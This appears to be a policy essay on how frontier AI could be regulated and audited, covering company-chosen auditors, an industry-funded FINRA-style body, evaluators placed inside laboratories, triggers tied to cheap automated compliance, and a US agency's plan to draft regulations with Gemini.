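According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. Each company picks its own auditor and method, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, which is responsible for getting problems fixed. A board that wants candid advice may well get it, but outsiders cannot tell a demanding audit from an easy one unless the company publishes the results. The accord therefore saves the government money but gives it little of the reliable information about the models that a regulator needs.

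### An industry regulator, or evaluators inside the laboratory

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

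FINRA charges its members fees, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. It spends more than $1 billion a year without relying on Congress for funding, and it does not have to follow federal pay scales. An AI regulator set up the same way would therefore avoid the budget and pay limits that have held back CAISI and the AI Office.

But FINRA also depends on a public agency. Ramzanali and Lenhart emphasise that FINRA enforces securities laws passed by Congress and that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its work. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage until the commission had reviewed the decision. An AI version would need a statute to enforce and a government agency with enough experts to overrule it. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with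 the commission's oversight.

FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can dominate it. An AI equivalent might have ten members, and the few that paid most of its budget would be the ones it most needed to supervise. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency, which would again face the problem of securing public money and recruiting staff.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that included placing evaluators inside the laboratories. Evaluators on site can watch tests as they happen and hear about failures that are left out of reports. They might have noticed the incidents that OpenAI did not report to the AI Office in 2026.

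Experience in other industries suggests that who employs these people matters a great deal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants and moves them after some years so that they do not become too close to the staff. Industry fees cover most of the cost. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation concluded that the agency had delegated too much and known too little about the flight-control system involved.

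Under the Institute for Progress's assumptions, placing two government evaluators at each of a dozen developers would cost about $8.4 million a year, which is cheap compared with most of the alternatives. It would be harder to find 24 qualified people who wouldn't soon leave for much better-paid jobs at the companies they were monitoring.

### Waiting until AI can do the compliance work

AI could reduce the amount of human work rather than change who pays for it. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect that AI will be able to test models, monitor them for incidents and file the required reports. They propose an "automatability trigger", under which a legislature passes a rule now that takes effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply.

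O'Keefe and Frazier illustrate this with a ban on exporting certain models' weights without permission. It would cover models that make someone without advanced training 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or that halve the cost of doing so. Human experts do much of the testing for these abilities today, which a large company can afford but a small one may not. The ban would therefore begin a month after the Commerce Secretary found that a suitable automated test existed. The test could misclassify no more than 1% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones, and cost no more than $10,000 per model. They offer these numbers only as examples.

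It would be very hard to show that a test met this standard. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, the department would have to try it on about 300 of them without a single miss. Far fewer than 300 such models exist, so the Secretary would have to accept indirect evidence or wait indefinitely. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that triggers would be difficult to design, and warn that someone could use a test that recognises dangerous models to train one.

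A trigger that delays a rule until AI makes testing cheaper would change both the rule's estimated cost and its starting date. Suppose companies have 200 models a year to test, and testing each one costs $500,000 by hand now but will cost $10,000 with AI later. The total would fall from $100 million a year to $2 million. If the rule prevents $60 million of expected harm a year, it would lose $40 million a year until the price falls and gain $58 million a year after that, so waiting is better. But if the rule prevents $300 million of expected harm a year, each year of waiting gives up $200 million in net benefits.

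A trigger is therefore useful only for a rule that is not yet worth its cost. In the first case, the rule should start once a test costs less than $300,000, because the total cost then drops below the $60 million benefit. A $10,000 trigger would delay the rule too long. To choose the right trigger price, the legislature needs an estimate of the benefits, the hardest number for agencies to produce.

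Dangerous models may also arrive before cheap tests do, in which case the rule would start too late. O'Keefe and Frazier accept this risk and say the choice depends on whether policymakers fear acting too early or too late more. For a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, setting a latest start date would limit the damage from a late start.

AI cannot speed up compliance with every requirement. If a rule makes a developer hold back a model's weights for six months, the wait will be six months however good the compliance software is. Some tests also need people, because they are meant to show what people can do with a model. Automation would help smaller companies most, because paperwork takes a bigger share of their budgets.

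Companies' use of AI for compliance might not help the regulator at all. A company whose AI writes its reports can easily send longer ones, and an agency with 36 people still has to read them. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest inspecting companies less often if they properly use an approved compliance tool, and letting the agency's own AI answer routine questions. Both would save staff time, but the agency would need engineers who could tell whether the tool worked and whether a company had given it incomplete information. It would also need several competing suppliers to keep the price down.

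### Drafting rules with AI

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use a version of Google's Gemini to draft regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's chief lawyer, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule.

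If the plan worked, it could cut a major rulemaking from the usual two and a half years to about nine months. That allows a month for drafting, 75 days for each of two OIRA reviews, 60 days for public comment and a month to answer the comments. But much of the usual time goes into collecting evidence and settling disagreements, and faster drafting does not remove that work.

Zerzan seemed less concerned about quality. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. In a demonstration, Gemini produced a document that appeared to lack the text of the regulation, one employee recalled. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people remained to find mistakes.

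Courts may not accept AI-assisted rules that are merely "good enough", and an agency saves no time if it loses a rule because of AI errors. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, notes that judges often examine rules closely for factual and logical errors. In a recent case, reported in The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies*, a judge suspended new conditions on federal grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. He found that the health department had not justified the conditions and that some of the studies it cited appeared not to exist, which he called a hallmark of AI-generated citations.

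Other mistakes will be harder to trace to AI. The law professor Bridget Dooling argues that agencies do not reveal which rules they wrote with AI, so opponents cannot know which ones to challenge on that ground (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026).

The Transportation Department may not be typical. The National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) finds that the Environmental Protection Agency's use of AI lags well behind its announcements. Many of the listed uses are routine, such as scheduling and comparing documents.

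### Better decisions, or better-looking reasons?

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argues that AI could help agencies gather information, reason about it and remember what they have learned, and could make their reasoning easier for outsiders to check. The economist James Broughel disagrees. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), he argues that poor incentives hold agencies back more than poor information does. If officials decide first and justify their decisions afterwards, AI will give them more polished justifications for the same decisions.

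Broughel also expects AI to make public comments less useful. A detailed technical comment used to take a lot of work, so it showed that the sender had something at stake and probably knew the subject. Once anyone can produce one with almost no effort, officials may start to ignore them all, and knowledgeable people will stop sending them. This would be a loss, because almost all of the 52 agency offices that the Government Accountability Office once surveyed said comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their rules. The loss would be greater for frontier AI, where developers know far more about their models than the agency does.

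Caputo replies that Congress, the courts and the public could also use AI to check what agencies do. He agrees that this would probably require legal reforms.

California's privacy rules provide some evidence both for and against relying on AI tools. An AI tool could probably have found the compounding error in the agency's cybercrime forecast in minutes. A consumer group or journalist who couldn't afford economists could then have raised it, as the Chamber of Commerce's consultants did. Yet the agency appears to have kept a disputed growth rate even after hearing from the consultants. An inexpensive check would have exposed the error sooner, but someone with authority over the agency would still have had to understand the objection and insist on a correction.
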